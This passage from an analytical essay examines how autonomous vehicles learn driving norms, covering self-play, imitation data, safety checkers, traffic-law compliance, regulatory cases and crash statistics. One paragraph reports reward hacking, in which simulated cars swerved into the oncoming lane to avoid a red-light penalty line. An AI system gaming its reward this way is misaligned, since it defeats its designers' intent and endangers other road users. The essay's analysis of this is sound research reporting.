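Apple researchers took self-play much further in 2025 with Gigaflow, which accumulated 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). Its developers reported more than 3 million simulated km between collisions or departures from the road. This isn't comparable to the roughly 800,000 km that US drivers average between police-reported crashes, because Gigaflow's cars were driving among copies of themselves. A group of cars that all drove on the left would also do well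 on that test, since they would never meet cars that drove on the right.

The developers also had to specify a fair amount by hand. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine individually tuned reward terms. They warn that without such terms, a car told only to reach its destination safely might drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

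An attempt to reproduce the approach shows what happens when such a list has gaps. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the system on real roads. On the test routes of CARLA, a public simulator, their two models had driving scores of about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The low scores don't refute the approach, since the models were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had never trained on CARLA's maps.

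The team did not penalise the car for driving past a stop sign without stopping, because their map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs. Of the 117 violations they watched, 62% happened when there was nobody the car needed to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. Only the remaining 14% were dangerous. Through self-play, the car had therefore mostly learned to give way to others at stop signs, but not the legal duty to stop at the sign.

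The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected, the car swerved into the oncoming lane and went round the end of the line, avoiding the penalty. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The reward was an incomplete instruction, like the one that led a robot to knock over a vase.

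*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found that practice alone, even up to 100 billion training steps, didn't close the gap between how well a system drove among copies of itself and how well it drove among cars controlled by a simple hand-written model. Gigaflow's remedy was to vary the rewards from car to car, so that each one practised among drivers with different priorities. Sisask and colleagues also did this, and some of their simulated drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else while others gave it little weight.

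#### Half an hour of human driving

Variety makes a car more robust, but it doesn't specifically teach it human conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore applied Lerer and Peysakhovich's idea to realistic roads. They first trained a network by behaviour cloning on as little as 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then ran self-play with a simple reward (+1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road) and a penalty for departing from what that network would probably have done.

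The penalty grows as the new policy moves further from the imitator. If the imitator gives waiting a 90% probability and the new policy gives it 80%, the penalty before weighting is about 0.04. If the new policy gives it only 10%, the penalty is about 1.76. The new policy can still depart from the imitator when the gain in reward outweighs the weighted penalty.

The results were tested on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed recorded human movements. SMART, the comparison method, relies mainly on imitation.

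| Method | Recorded driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal with no collision or departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play with imitation | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with imitation | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. In a closely related comparison, collisions were also milder, with the share involving a speed change above 15 mph falling from 23% to 2%. The cars kept longer gaps, cut in less and gave way more at junctions. They also took 64 steps to finish a scene instead of 38, and Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that people try to arrive on time rather than as early as possible.

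The gain is narrower than it looks from the collision figures alone. Departures from the road more than doubled, and the share of drives without any mishap hardly changed. The "thirty minutes" figure also excludes the recorded maps and starting positions that the simulator used. The demonstrations came only from the vehicle that carried Waymo's sensors, not from a cross-section of motorists. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The humans' movements were replayed and couldn't change in response to the car, so the test can't show whether real people would have understood the car's behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question how far the results carry over to real roads.

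Other researchers disagree about how closely self-play should follow human data. *SPACeR* (2025) ties it to a large model of human driving, because cars that only maximise rewards may behave unpredictably around people. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation stops a policy from exploring beyond the recorded demonstrations. Staying close to human data seems right for conventions, since a better way of signalling is useless if nobody else knows it. The objection has more force when a car must avoid a crash that no recorded driver faced.

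### From camera images to reasons

Most of the systems described so far receive a description of the scene in which boxes already mark every vehicle. End-to-end networks can also use details that the boxes leave out, such as a driver's raised hand. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to these networks, using a simulator that produces images fast enough for large-scale practice. It builds on DAgger, a method that addresses compounding errors. The learner drives, an expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and those situations are added to the training data.

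The other recent change is the use of language. In October 2025, NVIDIA researchers described Alpamayo-R1, a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what to do and why, and produces a trajectory. A typical explanation might be that a van ahead is unloading and the oncoming lane is clear, so the car should move out to pass. Software and people both helped label the training data, which link each driving decision to its causes in the scene. The hope is that the general knowledge a language model learns from text and pictures, such as knowledge about vans, floods and children, will help where driving data are lacking.

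NVIDIA reported that its model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. Both the figure and the baseline are NVIDIA's own, but the company released the model, so outsiders can test such claims. An improvement of "up to" 12% on selected cases doesn't establish how often the car would do the wrong thing on a real street.

Waymo's *WOD-E2E*, the collection of rare scenes mentioned earlier, gives a somewhat more independent measure. Human raters gave several possible paths through each scene a score out of 10, and a model's path scores well if it stays close to one the raters liked. This is better than rewarding similarity to what the recorded driver did, because there may be several good ways past a fallen ladder. Poutine, a vision-language model, won the 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99 on a test set whose ratings Waymo had withheld.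 On a separate set, an earlier stage of the model scored 8.12, almost as high as the human driver's own path.

That is impressive for such unusual scenes, and it counts against the view that learned systems can only handle common situations. But Waymo chose the scenes, and the test is open-loop, meaning it scores a few seconds of a proposed path that no car then drives. *ChauffeurNet* showed how badly that kind of test can rank driving systems. Waymo's crash record on real roads comes from the most demanding kind of closed-loop driving, but it describes a whole fleet and can't show how much learning contributed.

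### Does learning escape the limits of written rules?

Learning avoids the limits of explicit instructions, as the example of construction zones suggested, but the self-play results show that people still have to specify some things by hand. The designers chose nine reward terms, a line to represent a red light, a penalty of −10 for collisions and a source of demonstrations. These choices are far shorter than a rulebook, but each can have gaps that only appear once the car starts driving.

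#### Rare cases

*ChauffeurNet*'s 60 days of driving come to 1,440 hours, or about four years for someone who drives an hour a day. An event that a motorist meets once in ten years has about a two-in-three chance of being absent from a dataset that size. Modern fleets record far more, but an event that appears in the data may still have little influence on training. If police officers directing traffic by hand make up one example in 100,000, a network that gets every one of them wrong can still be right in 99.999% of cases, so training to improve average performance does little to correct the error.

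Engineers can give such examples more weight or create them in simulation. But Lu and colleagues found that behaviour cloning got worse when trained only on the most difficult 1% of scenes, because it no longer had enough examples. Simulating them requires a believable model of what people do in an emergency. In *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, her notes on a research workshop, Cornelisse (2025) reports that researchers now model ordinary driving well but still struggle with rare, high-stakes situations. She suggests this is because the data are sparse and sensitive, and because people respond to the same emergency in different ways.

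#### Common behaviour and right behaviour

A system that learns by imitating drivers cannot distinguish good habits from bad ones. If most recorded drivers roll slowly through stop signs at empty intersections, it learns to do the same. A network that chooses actions with the same frequencies as people will also copy rare mistakes. If one driver in 200 looks at a phone and brakes late, the network will brake late about once in 200 approaches, even though it is not distracted.

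The usual answer is to choose better people to learn from. Bansal and colleagues used expert drivers, and Waymo's raters could prefer a path that the recorded driver hadn't taken. But somebody has to decide who counts as an expert, which is as hard as identifying Gibea and Uszkai's wise drivers. A model that drives more like a human can also be less safe. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, SMART scored highest on resemblance to human driving (0.755, against 0.725 for self-play with 30 minutes of human data) but had more than twice the rate of at-fault collisions.

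Autonomous vehicles should probably imitate human drivers on questions where the common answer is right *because* it is common, such as which side to drive on or what a gap in the queue means. Imitation is a much poorer guide to how fast to pass a school, because most drivers can be wrong about that.

#### Inspecting a learned norm

Engineers mostly have to infer a learned norm from the model's behaviour, because it is spread over thousands or billions of parameters rather than written down as a rule anyone can read. One way to do this is to change one thing in a scene at a time. Bansal and colleagues ran 20 scenes with and without the stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the full version of their model responded correctly every time. That is decent evidence that the model had learned to stop for signs, but this kind of test only covers the factors that somebody thought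 to vary.

Another way is to build a readable part into the network. Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases*, did this for drivers on a main road who meet a car trying to merge. Their network doesn't output an acceleration directly. It estimates the driver's desired speed, preferred gap and similar quantities, plus two attention weights that add up to 1, and a hand-written formula then computes

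acceleration = *w₁* × (response to the car in front) + *w₂* × (response to the merging car).

If *w₂* is close to 1, the network predicts that the driver will give way, which an engineer can see immediately. Arbabi and colleagues report that this interpretability did not reduce accuracy. But the simulated drivers in their test followed the same hand-written formula, so the network had the right structure from the start, and real drivers may not fit that formula as well.

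When a driving model explains its actions in words, the explanation may not be what caused them. NVIDIA reported that further training improved the agreement between Alpamayo-R1's reasoning and its actions by 37%, which implies that the two didn't always agree before. NVIDIA also presents Alpamayo as a teacher model for smaller models that run in the car, and a smaller model may copy the driving without the reasons behind it. Cornelisse notes that researchers don't agree on what "interpretable" means, and asks whether a hand-written model with 20 interacting parameters still qualifies.

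### Why explicit checks remain

Developers therefore seldom let a learned planner control the car unsupervised. Often the planner proposes one or more trajectories, and separate software tests them against a few explicit limits. The car follows the best trajectory that passes, or performs a fallback manoeuvre if none does. Bansal and colleagues suggested a version of this in 2018. Their network gave a probability for each possible next position, so software could rule out positions that would break the speed limit and choose from the rest. Lu and colleagues said their method was compatible with a rule-based fallback layer. NVIDIA's driving software runs a conventional safety system in parallel with the end-to-end one, and Waymo's explicit layer of objects and lanes allows similar checks.

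Engineers can prove properties of a short checker that they can't prove of a large network, and when a law changes, they can edit one line instead of collecting new recordings. The checker also catches dangerous trajectories. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 100,000 decisions and the checker misses one in 100 of those. If the two fail independently, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in ten million decisions. But if both rely on the same perception software and it misses a motorcycle, the checker will approve a path straight through the motorcycle.

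A checker can also undo what the planner has learned. Suppose recorded drivers follow each other at 30 metres when travelling at 72 km/h, and the network copies them. Mobileye's formula gave a longer minimum distance with every set of values tried earlier, so a checker based on it would reject ordinary human driving nearly all the time. Engineers can loosen the values until normal driving passes, but the limit is then partly based on the human habits it was meant to guard against.

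The choice is most awkward when the limit is a traffic law. A checker that forbids every crossing of a solid line will keep the car stuck behind the delivery van, even if the planner has learned well when people go round. If engineers leave that law out, the car can go round the van, but it can also copy drivers who cross the line just to save a few seconds.

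## When custom and traffic law disagree

An engineer who decides whether the checker should enforce the solid line beside the delivery van also decides whether the car may break the law when most drivers would. Some engineers and commentators have argued that an AV must sometimes break the law, because a car that obeys every rule is a hazard among people who don't. This argument depends partly on how often people break the rules.

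### How often people break the rules

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, measured this in Waymo's public motion dataset, which contains more than 100,000 twenty-second recordings of traffic in six US cities. They checked every vehicle once a second against two rules. For following distance, they used the American rule of thumb that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front:

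distance score = actual gap ÷ distance the car covers in three seconds

A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a gap of 24 metres scores 0.8. For speed, the score is the limit divided by the car's speed, so 36 mph in a 30 mph zone scores 0.83. Both scores have a maximum of 1, which means full compliance.

The average was 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. Just over half of drivers kept the full three seconds, and more than 60% stayed within the speed limit. Hardly anyone scored below 0.75 for speed, which corresponds to driving a third over the limit. (Bogdoll and colleagues give this as 25% over, apparently a slip.)

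The distance result overstates how well drivers keep their distance, because the method gives a perfect score to anyone with no car close ahead. The share keeping a three-second gap must be lower among drivers who were following another car. The three-second rule is advice, so breaking it isn't necessarily illegal. The speed result leaves out cars travelling below 80% of the limit, to exclude queues and parked cars.

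British drivers often break the speed limit on some roads. The Department for Transport measures speeds with automatic counters at places where drivers are mostly free to choose their speed. In 2023, a little under half of cars exceeded the limit on motorways and on 30 mph roads, but only about a tenth did so on single carriageways with the national speed limit.

There is less evidence on rolling stops. John Trinkaus, a business professor, watched drivers at a stop sign in a New York suburb and reported that the share who stopped completely fell from more than a third in 1979 to about 1% in the mid-1990s. This suggests that drivers in some places almost entirely ignore the duty to stop, though observations from one junction thirty years ago can't establish a national rate.

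### The argument for joining in

The argument for following unlawful customs runs roughly as follows:

1. Other drivers expect an AV to do what most drivers do, even where that is illegal.
2. A car that does something unexpected is dangerous.
3. So an AV is sometimes safer if it breaks the law in the usual way.

Nyholm and Smids (2018), in *Automated cars meet human drivers*, describe how the view that AVs should sometimes break traffic rules, as people do, spread after 2015, when most reported AV crashes involved human drivers rear-ending slow-moving automated cars. A consultant to a Dutch government programme proposed "naughty software" that would break rules where many people do. The engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton argued in 2016 that people don't treat traffic rules as absolute, so AVs shouldn't either if they are to coexist with human drivers. Google was once willing to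 let its cars exceed the speed limit by up to 16 km/h if that was safer. Raj Rajkumar's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University debated the question and decided its cars would obey the rules.

The first premise is weaker than it sounds. If more than half of drivers on city streets keep to the limit, a car that also does so can't surprise anyone much. Most speeding is also a habit rather than a convention in Lewis's sense, since a driver on an empty road speeds because it suits her, whatever others do. It becomes more like a convention on a crowded motorway, where each driver has a reason to match the others. Stop signs may be another exception, because a driver who expects the car in front to roll through may move too early and hit it when it stops.

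Researchers have tested the second premise for speed. David Solomon's 1964 study of US rural highways compared the pre-crash speeds of about 10,000 drivers with the speeds of ordinary traffic. Crash rates were lowest near the average speed and rose steeply for cars going much slower or much faster. People still cite this result to argue for keeping up with traffic, but the pre-crash speeds were estimates, and the slow group included drivers who were slowing to turn.

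Craig Kloeden and colleagues used a better design in Adelaide in 1997. They reconstructed the speeds of 151 cars in injury crashes in 60 km/h zones, excluding cars that were turning or slowing. They then compared each car with four others that had passed the same place at a similar time without crashing. The risk of a crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above 60, and cars below 60 had no higher risk than those at the limit. This fits the IIHS finding that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars, though neither result covers freeways, where the argument for matching the speed of traffic is strongest.

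Suppose an AV on a freeway drives at the limit of 65 mph while everyone else drives at 75. If the next lane carries 1,500 cars an hour, about 200 of them will overtake the AV every hour, each with a small chance of a mistake. Driving at 75 would avoid most of these encounters. But if something blocks the road, an AV that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 mph. If it started from 75, it would still be travelling at about 40 mph after that distance. Driving faster therefore reduces the risk from overtaking cars but increases the risk from obstacles, and it is hard to know which matters more without data from that road.

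Even if both premises held, the conclusion would still depend on the AV having no lawful way to avoid surprising people. Nyholm and Smids object that advocates of rule-breaking usually compare it only with doing nothing. An AV can keep to the slow lane, leave the freeway earlier or take a route with a lower speed limit.

An AV can also *expect* an unlawful custom without following it. In Pittsburgh, an AV going straight can wait briefly after the light turns green to let an oncoming driver turn left, since waiting rarely breaks any law. When the AV is the one turning left, it doesn't have to turn ahead of oncoming traffic. A car that assumed everyone obeyed the law would be dangerous, so the AV's prediction software should have learned that people speed and roll through stop signs, but its planner doesn't have to copy them.

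### Avoiding harm

The reason for breaking a traffic law matters, and almost everybody accepts avoiding a collision as a good one. Ford had a policy of always following the law, and Gerdes worked with the company on whether that policy should apply to automated driving. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he explains that he and his collaborators looked beyond the traffic code to appeal court decisions and jury instructions. They concluded that drivers owe other road users a duty of care, which drivers meet by following traffic law except when they have to break it to avoid a collision.

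For example, if a cyclist swerves into the AV's lane and the opposite lane is empty, the AV may cross the double yellow line. In Gerdes's view, this breaks the traffic code but not the law as a whole, because the law includes the duty of care. If a car is in the opposite lane, the AV must not swerve into it, even if hitting the cyclist seems likely to cause more harm. The cyclist created the conflict, and the AV should do everything it physically can to avoid him without involving anybody else.

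That gives engineers a much clearer instruction than "follow custom". Gerdes thinks it comes down to a few simple rules, such as keeping a safe distance and driving at a reasonable and prudent speed. Smith, in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, similarly suggests handling emergencies by giving weights to general rules such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane, and accepting that this will sometimes fail. Both proposals still require judgement, because a reasonable speed depends on circumstances nobody has listed, and the software must decide within a fraction of a second whether crossing the line is necessary.

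Someone who favours strict obedience can accept nearly all of this, since a driver who relies on a legal exception is still obeying the law. Article 5 in the Netherlands works similarly. Strict obedience is a more demanding position where the law makes no exception.

### Getting past an obstruction

Nyholm and Smids describe a car that comes to a large branch in its lane on an otherwise empty road, where a double line marks the edge of the lane. Nearly every human driver would cross the line, but Gerdes's stated test allows breaking the rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. Since nobody will get hurt if the car waits, the test would seem to keep it behind the branch.

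Their own suggestion is to ask a person in the car whether it is safe and sensible to cross. This is hard for the software to decide but easy for a human, who could make this one decision without taking over all the driving. They also discuss reducing friction between AVs and people in two other ways, by making AVs drive more like people or by making people drive more like AVs.

A robotaxi may be empty, so the person would have to work remotely. That can work for one branch, but the San Francisco power cut showed what can happen when hundreds of cars request help at once. Nyholm and Smids also reasonably require that the task be one an average person can perform. This condition allows asking someone to look at a branch but rules out asking a passenger to take over moments before a crash.

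The case for letting the AV cross without asking is fairly strong. A solid line exists mainly to keep drivers out of the path of oncoming cars they can't see in time. If the AV can see far enough and the obstruction isn't about to move, crossing creates little of that danger, while waiting blocks everyone behind. Engineers could allow crossing only at low speed, with a clear view, and after the obstruction has stayed put for a set time, and they could record every crossing for the regulator. Better still, legislators could write the exception into the law, as Britain has for stationary vehicles. Human drivers would then have the same permission, and companies wouldn't have to decide privately which laws to ignore.

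Illegal parking fits this group less clearly. A driver who double-parks to let somebody out may have found no legal space, or just wanted to save the passenger a walk. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines of $957,008, or about $115 each. The rate rose from 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026, but the fleet also grew quickly, so the increase doesn't show that individual cars parked worse. Many human drivers, especially parcel delivery drivers, treat such tickets as a business expense, but other people still have to steer round the parked car.

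### Keeping up with traffic

Speeding with the flow and rolling through empty junctions are the hardest violations to defend. Gerdes says some people in the industry use "naturalistic driving" to mean that an AV should speed if humans do, and he replies that this has no legal basis. His position here is stricter than the one he defended with Thornton in 2016, at least as Nyholm and Smids report it.

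Nyholm and Smids give a moral reason to agree with him. Speed limits express a level of risk that a society has accepted democratically, and speeding exposes other people to more risk than that, so AVs should not be built to speed just because drivers commonly do. They recommend taking the lawful and morally better behaviour as the standard, whether it is that of human drivers or AVs, and changing the other group's behaviour to match.

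Brief speeding is easier to justify than sustained speeding. If an AV is merging onto a freeway with a 65 mph limit and the only gap is between cars travelling at 75, it may be safer to match their speed for a few seconds. This is similar to breaking a rule to avoid a collision, whereas staying at 75 for the next half-hour mostly saves time.

One driver who copies the local speed has almost no effect on the custom, but thousands of AVs that copy it would make the custom harder to change. AVs that keep to the limit would have the opposite effect, since on a road with one lane in each direction, a single car driving at the limit sets the speed for everyone behind it. Some of those drivers will be annoyed, and a few will overtake where they shouldn't, so keeping to the limit also carries some risk.

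#### Changing the people instead

Nyholm and Smids's most unusual option is to make people drive more like AVs, for example by fitting cars with speed limiters, or with alcohol locks that stop a drunk driver from starting the car. If human drivers couldn't speed, an AV would never have to exceed the speed limit to merge with them. It would also have a smaller range of human behaviour to predict, and both the AV and the human drivers would have more time to correct a misunderstanding.

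One objection to compulsory speed limiters is that they take away drivers' freedom. A Canadian truck driver argued this in court and won, but another court overturned the decision. Nyholm and Smids answer that drivers have no legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only their physical ability to do it. A subtler objection, drawn from legal philosophy, is that human dignity involves being able to apply the law to oneself rather than being forced to comply. They reply that safety matters more on the road, and that drivers would still have plenty of other rules to apply for themselves.

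Nyholm and Smids add that if AVs prove much safer, anyone who keeps driving by hand will come under moral pressure to accept extra precautions. This seems right in principle, but it depends on AVs being safer than that particular driver, not just safer than the average one. Devices also help only with rules they can enforce, and a speed limiter can't make drivers take turns at a merge. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override it, so it is much weaker than the devices Nyholm and Smids discuss.

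### Whose customs count

"Drive as people here do" is an unclear instruction, because the people on one street don't all want the same thing. Drivers outside a school may habitually exceed the limit by 5 mph, while the parents who cross there wish they wouldn't. Pedestrians bear most of the risk of a custom that the drivers set. Traffic recordings show what the drivers did but very little of what the parents thought of it. This is a good reason not to infer a custom from average recorded driving when the people it endangers had no part in making it.

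Tesla has promised European authorities that its cars won't exceed the speed limit by more than 10%, according to *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS. The report also says Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium have provisionally approved the company's driver assistance. A 10% margin is 3 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and 12 km/h on a 120 km/h motorway. It reflects what regulators would tolerate more than how local people drive, which has the advantage that voters can object to it. The report also mentions tests in Belgium and Denmark in which the cars had trouble reading speed limits. A car that misreads the limit may exceed the real one by more than 10%.

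### Tesla's rolling stops and red lights

Tesla once wrote an unlawful custom into its software as an explicit rule. From October 2020, its Full Self-Driving test software could pass through an all-way stop without stopping completely. According to the company's recall filing, it did this only if the driver had enabled the feature, the car was moving at less than 5.6 mph, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good enough, and the software had detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

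These conditions make the feature more careful than many human rolling stops. Its defenders could also point out that a person stops partly to look both ways, while the car's cameras cover every direction continuously. At 5.6 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs less than 2 metres to stop. But the conditions cover only what the software has detected. A full stop gives it extra time to notice a cyclist it has missed, and clearly shows the cyclist that the car is waiting.

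NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022, and the company agreed to recall nearly 54,000 cars, although it knew of no crashes that the feature had caused. Tesla completed the remedy in February with a software update that switched the feature off. In late 2026, the case matters mainly as a precedent, because a US regulator treated a deliberate, common traffic violation as a safety defect. Tesla remained interested in assertive driving, however, and in October 2025 it released a profile called "Mad Max", which it described as faster and quicker to change lanes than its "Hurry" profile.

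The same month, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. In one common type, the car drove into a junction against a red light, sometimes after stopping completely. Several of these incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. In the other common type, the car entered an oncoming lane. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) counted 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports, and added violations at railway crossings to the alleged defect.

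Most of these incidents look more like errors in perception or planning than adherence to custom, because no community of drivers expects people to set off while the light is still red. The investigation is therefore weak evidence about whether AVs should imitate unlawful habits, but it shows why regulators might distrust a company that says its software breaks rules only when that is safe.

By November 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or closed the case, which apparently remains a preliminary evaluation. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the agency moves to the next stage, an engineering analysis, when it has enough information to suggest that a problem may be real and significant. NHTSA has moved a separate investigation, into how the same software performs in glare and fog, to that stage.

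A petition about Tesla's robotaxis bears more directly on custom. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner submitted three videos as evidence that the cars speed near schools. The agency counts four incidents, none of them a crash, and estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. It has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. The videos can't show whether the cars copied human drivers, missed the signs or followed a deliberate setting.

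### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo's cars had the opposite reputation for years. In late 2025 Chris Ludwick, a product manager at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that Waymo had been making its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Google had the same aim in 2015. According to Nyholm and Smids, it said its test cars would drive more "aggressively" but still obey every rule.

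Those two goals are compatible. A car can set off promptly when its turn comes at a four-way stop, creep forward to show that it is about to go, or accept a slightly smaller gap without breaking the law. These behaviors keep the car from always waiting, and they probably account for much of what people want when they ask for AVs to drive more like humans.

Assertive driving can easily become a traffic violation, though. Leaving a smaller gap, for example, becomes tailgating if the gap is too short. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports on video of a Waymo trying to get round Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. Drivers ordinarily pass slower vehicles on freeways, but these patrol cars were slow because they were holding traffic back. Nothing published so far connects the incident to Waymo's more assertive driving style, and the software may have failed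 to recognise what the police were doing. The incident happened shortly before California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo has released no measure of how assertive its cars are or how often they break traffic laws, so outsiders can't tell whether the more assertive style has increased violations.

### Citing a car with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to ticket. The officers spoke to a company representative over the car's loudspeaker but had no legal means of issuing a citation on the spot, according to GeekWeek Interia's Polish article *Zmiana przepisów. Co się dzieje, gdy samochody autonomiczne łamią prawo?* Parking tickets have not posed the same problem, because an officer can leave one on the windscreen and the fleet's owner pays.

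California closed part of the gap on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees an AV apparently break a traffic law can now send its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) gives a 24-hour deadline for serious cases. Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no penalty points, because there is no licence to put them on. The state can enforce it by restricting, suspending or revoking the company's permit.

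Philip Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, whereas a record of violations allows the regulator to act on a pattern. After a few months, it is still unclear whether the regulator will do so. Looking for patterns makes sense when every car runs the same software, because if one car makes an illegal U-turn, all the others might do the same in its place. However, California has chosen fines for one type of obstruction. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports on a new law that penalises companies when the obstruction lasts more than 30 minutes.

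### Liability for a deliberate violation

For driver assistance such as Tesla's, NHTSA says the person at the wheel remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law, even when the software chose the manoeuvre. The agency is therefore asking whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. When a car has no driver, the responsibility has to fall on a company. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives, and it protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for most of what the car does while driving itself.

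Compensation after a crash is separate from punishment. In many US states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if it causes the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. Courts generally excuse the breach if obeying would have been more dangerous. This exception helps a company whose car crossed a line to avoid a cyclist, but does little for one whose car was speeding because everyone else was. Crossing a line to pass a branch falls between the two, and the company would probably have to show that the car could detect that the road was clear.

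A company that programs a violation is also in a worse position than a motorist who commits one. The motorist can say that she misjudged her speed, but the company may have a design document showing that engineers chose the margin over the limit and lawyers approved it. The company's intent is less clear when it trains a network on human driving, because nobody may have decided that the car should roll through stop signs. But once the company learns of the habit from its own tests or from police notices, it chooses to keep the habit if the next release doesn't fix it.

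## Gradual integration into traffic

De Freitas and his co-authors expect companies to keep improving AVs through software updates, while other people's expectations and habits change as the cars become familiar. Their "more gradual process" can be divided into four parts:

1. Operators open roads and conditions in stages. They start where driving is easy, move on when the results are good enough, and go back a stage when they aren't.
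2. Engineers correct the software from what happens on the road.
3. Other road users adapt to the cars.
4. Regulators keep the cars under review after launch and can withdraw their approval.

The fourth part extends De Freitas and colleagues' proposal to test common sense together with the road rules. A person who passes a driving test will drive roughly the same way the next day, but an AV that passes may have new software a month later.

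Each part of gradual integration can succeed while another fails. NHTSA records show that after the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted where its cars could go before it had a permanent fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's school district urged bus drivers to take extra care when a Waymo is near a scheduled stop. If that care prevents an injury, people will have adapted successfully to software that engineers haven't corrected. A correction can also undo an adaptation. An update that makes a car more assertive may endanger pedestrians who have learned that it always gives way.

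Some learning on public roads is probably unavoidable. Researchers quoted in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) estimate that testing the full range of situations by traditional methods could take decades, or hundreds of millions of miles.

Operators have expanded gradually. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have driverless cars within a few years. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) forecast in *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* that AVs would spread region by region, and that widespread deployment without safety drivers would take at least a decade. Their forecast has proved much more accurate than Brin's. But operators don't always wait for problems to be corrected before expanding. Waymo began service in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston in late February 2026, while two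 federal agencies were still investigating how its cars behaved around school buses in Austin (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The company could point to a software update, but investigators hadn't yet established whether it was enough.

### What crash rates can show

Waymo has by far the most evidence on crashes. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. They compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles, on similar roads and in the same places. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96% lower, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than the human benchmark in any of the eleven crash types they examined.

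A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims instead. It was led by Luigi Di Lillo, one of De Freitas's co-authors on the 2021 paper. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from the benchmark. That is a 92% reduction, but two claims are too few to estimate it precisely. Waymo's true average over that distance could be as high as about seven claims, which would make the reduction closer to 72%.

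The IIHS comparison is more independent because no Waymo employee took part, although it relied on the company's mileage figures. It found an overall reduction of 68%, based on 64 crashes. Chance variation in that count gives a range of about 59% to 75%, which doesn't account for any uncertainty in the human rate. The studies count different events, so their percentages needn't agree.

All three depend on a good human benchmark. Many people don't report minor crashes, while AV companies have to report nearly all of theirs. NHTSA has estimated that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Correcting for this raises the human rate by roughly half, which makes the AVs look better, but the correction is itself an estimate.

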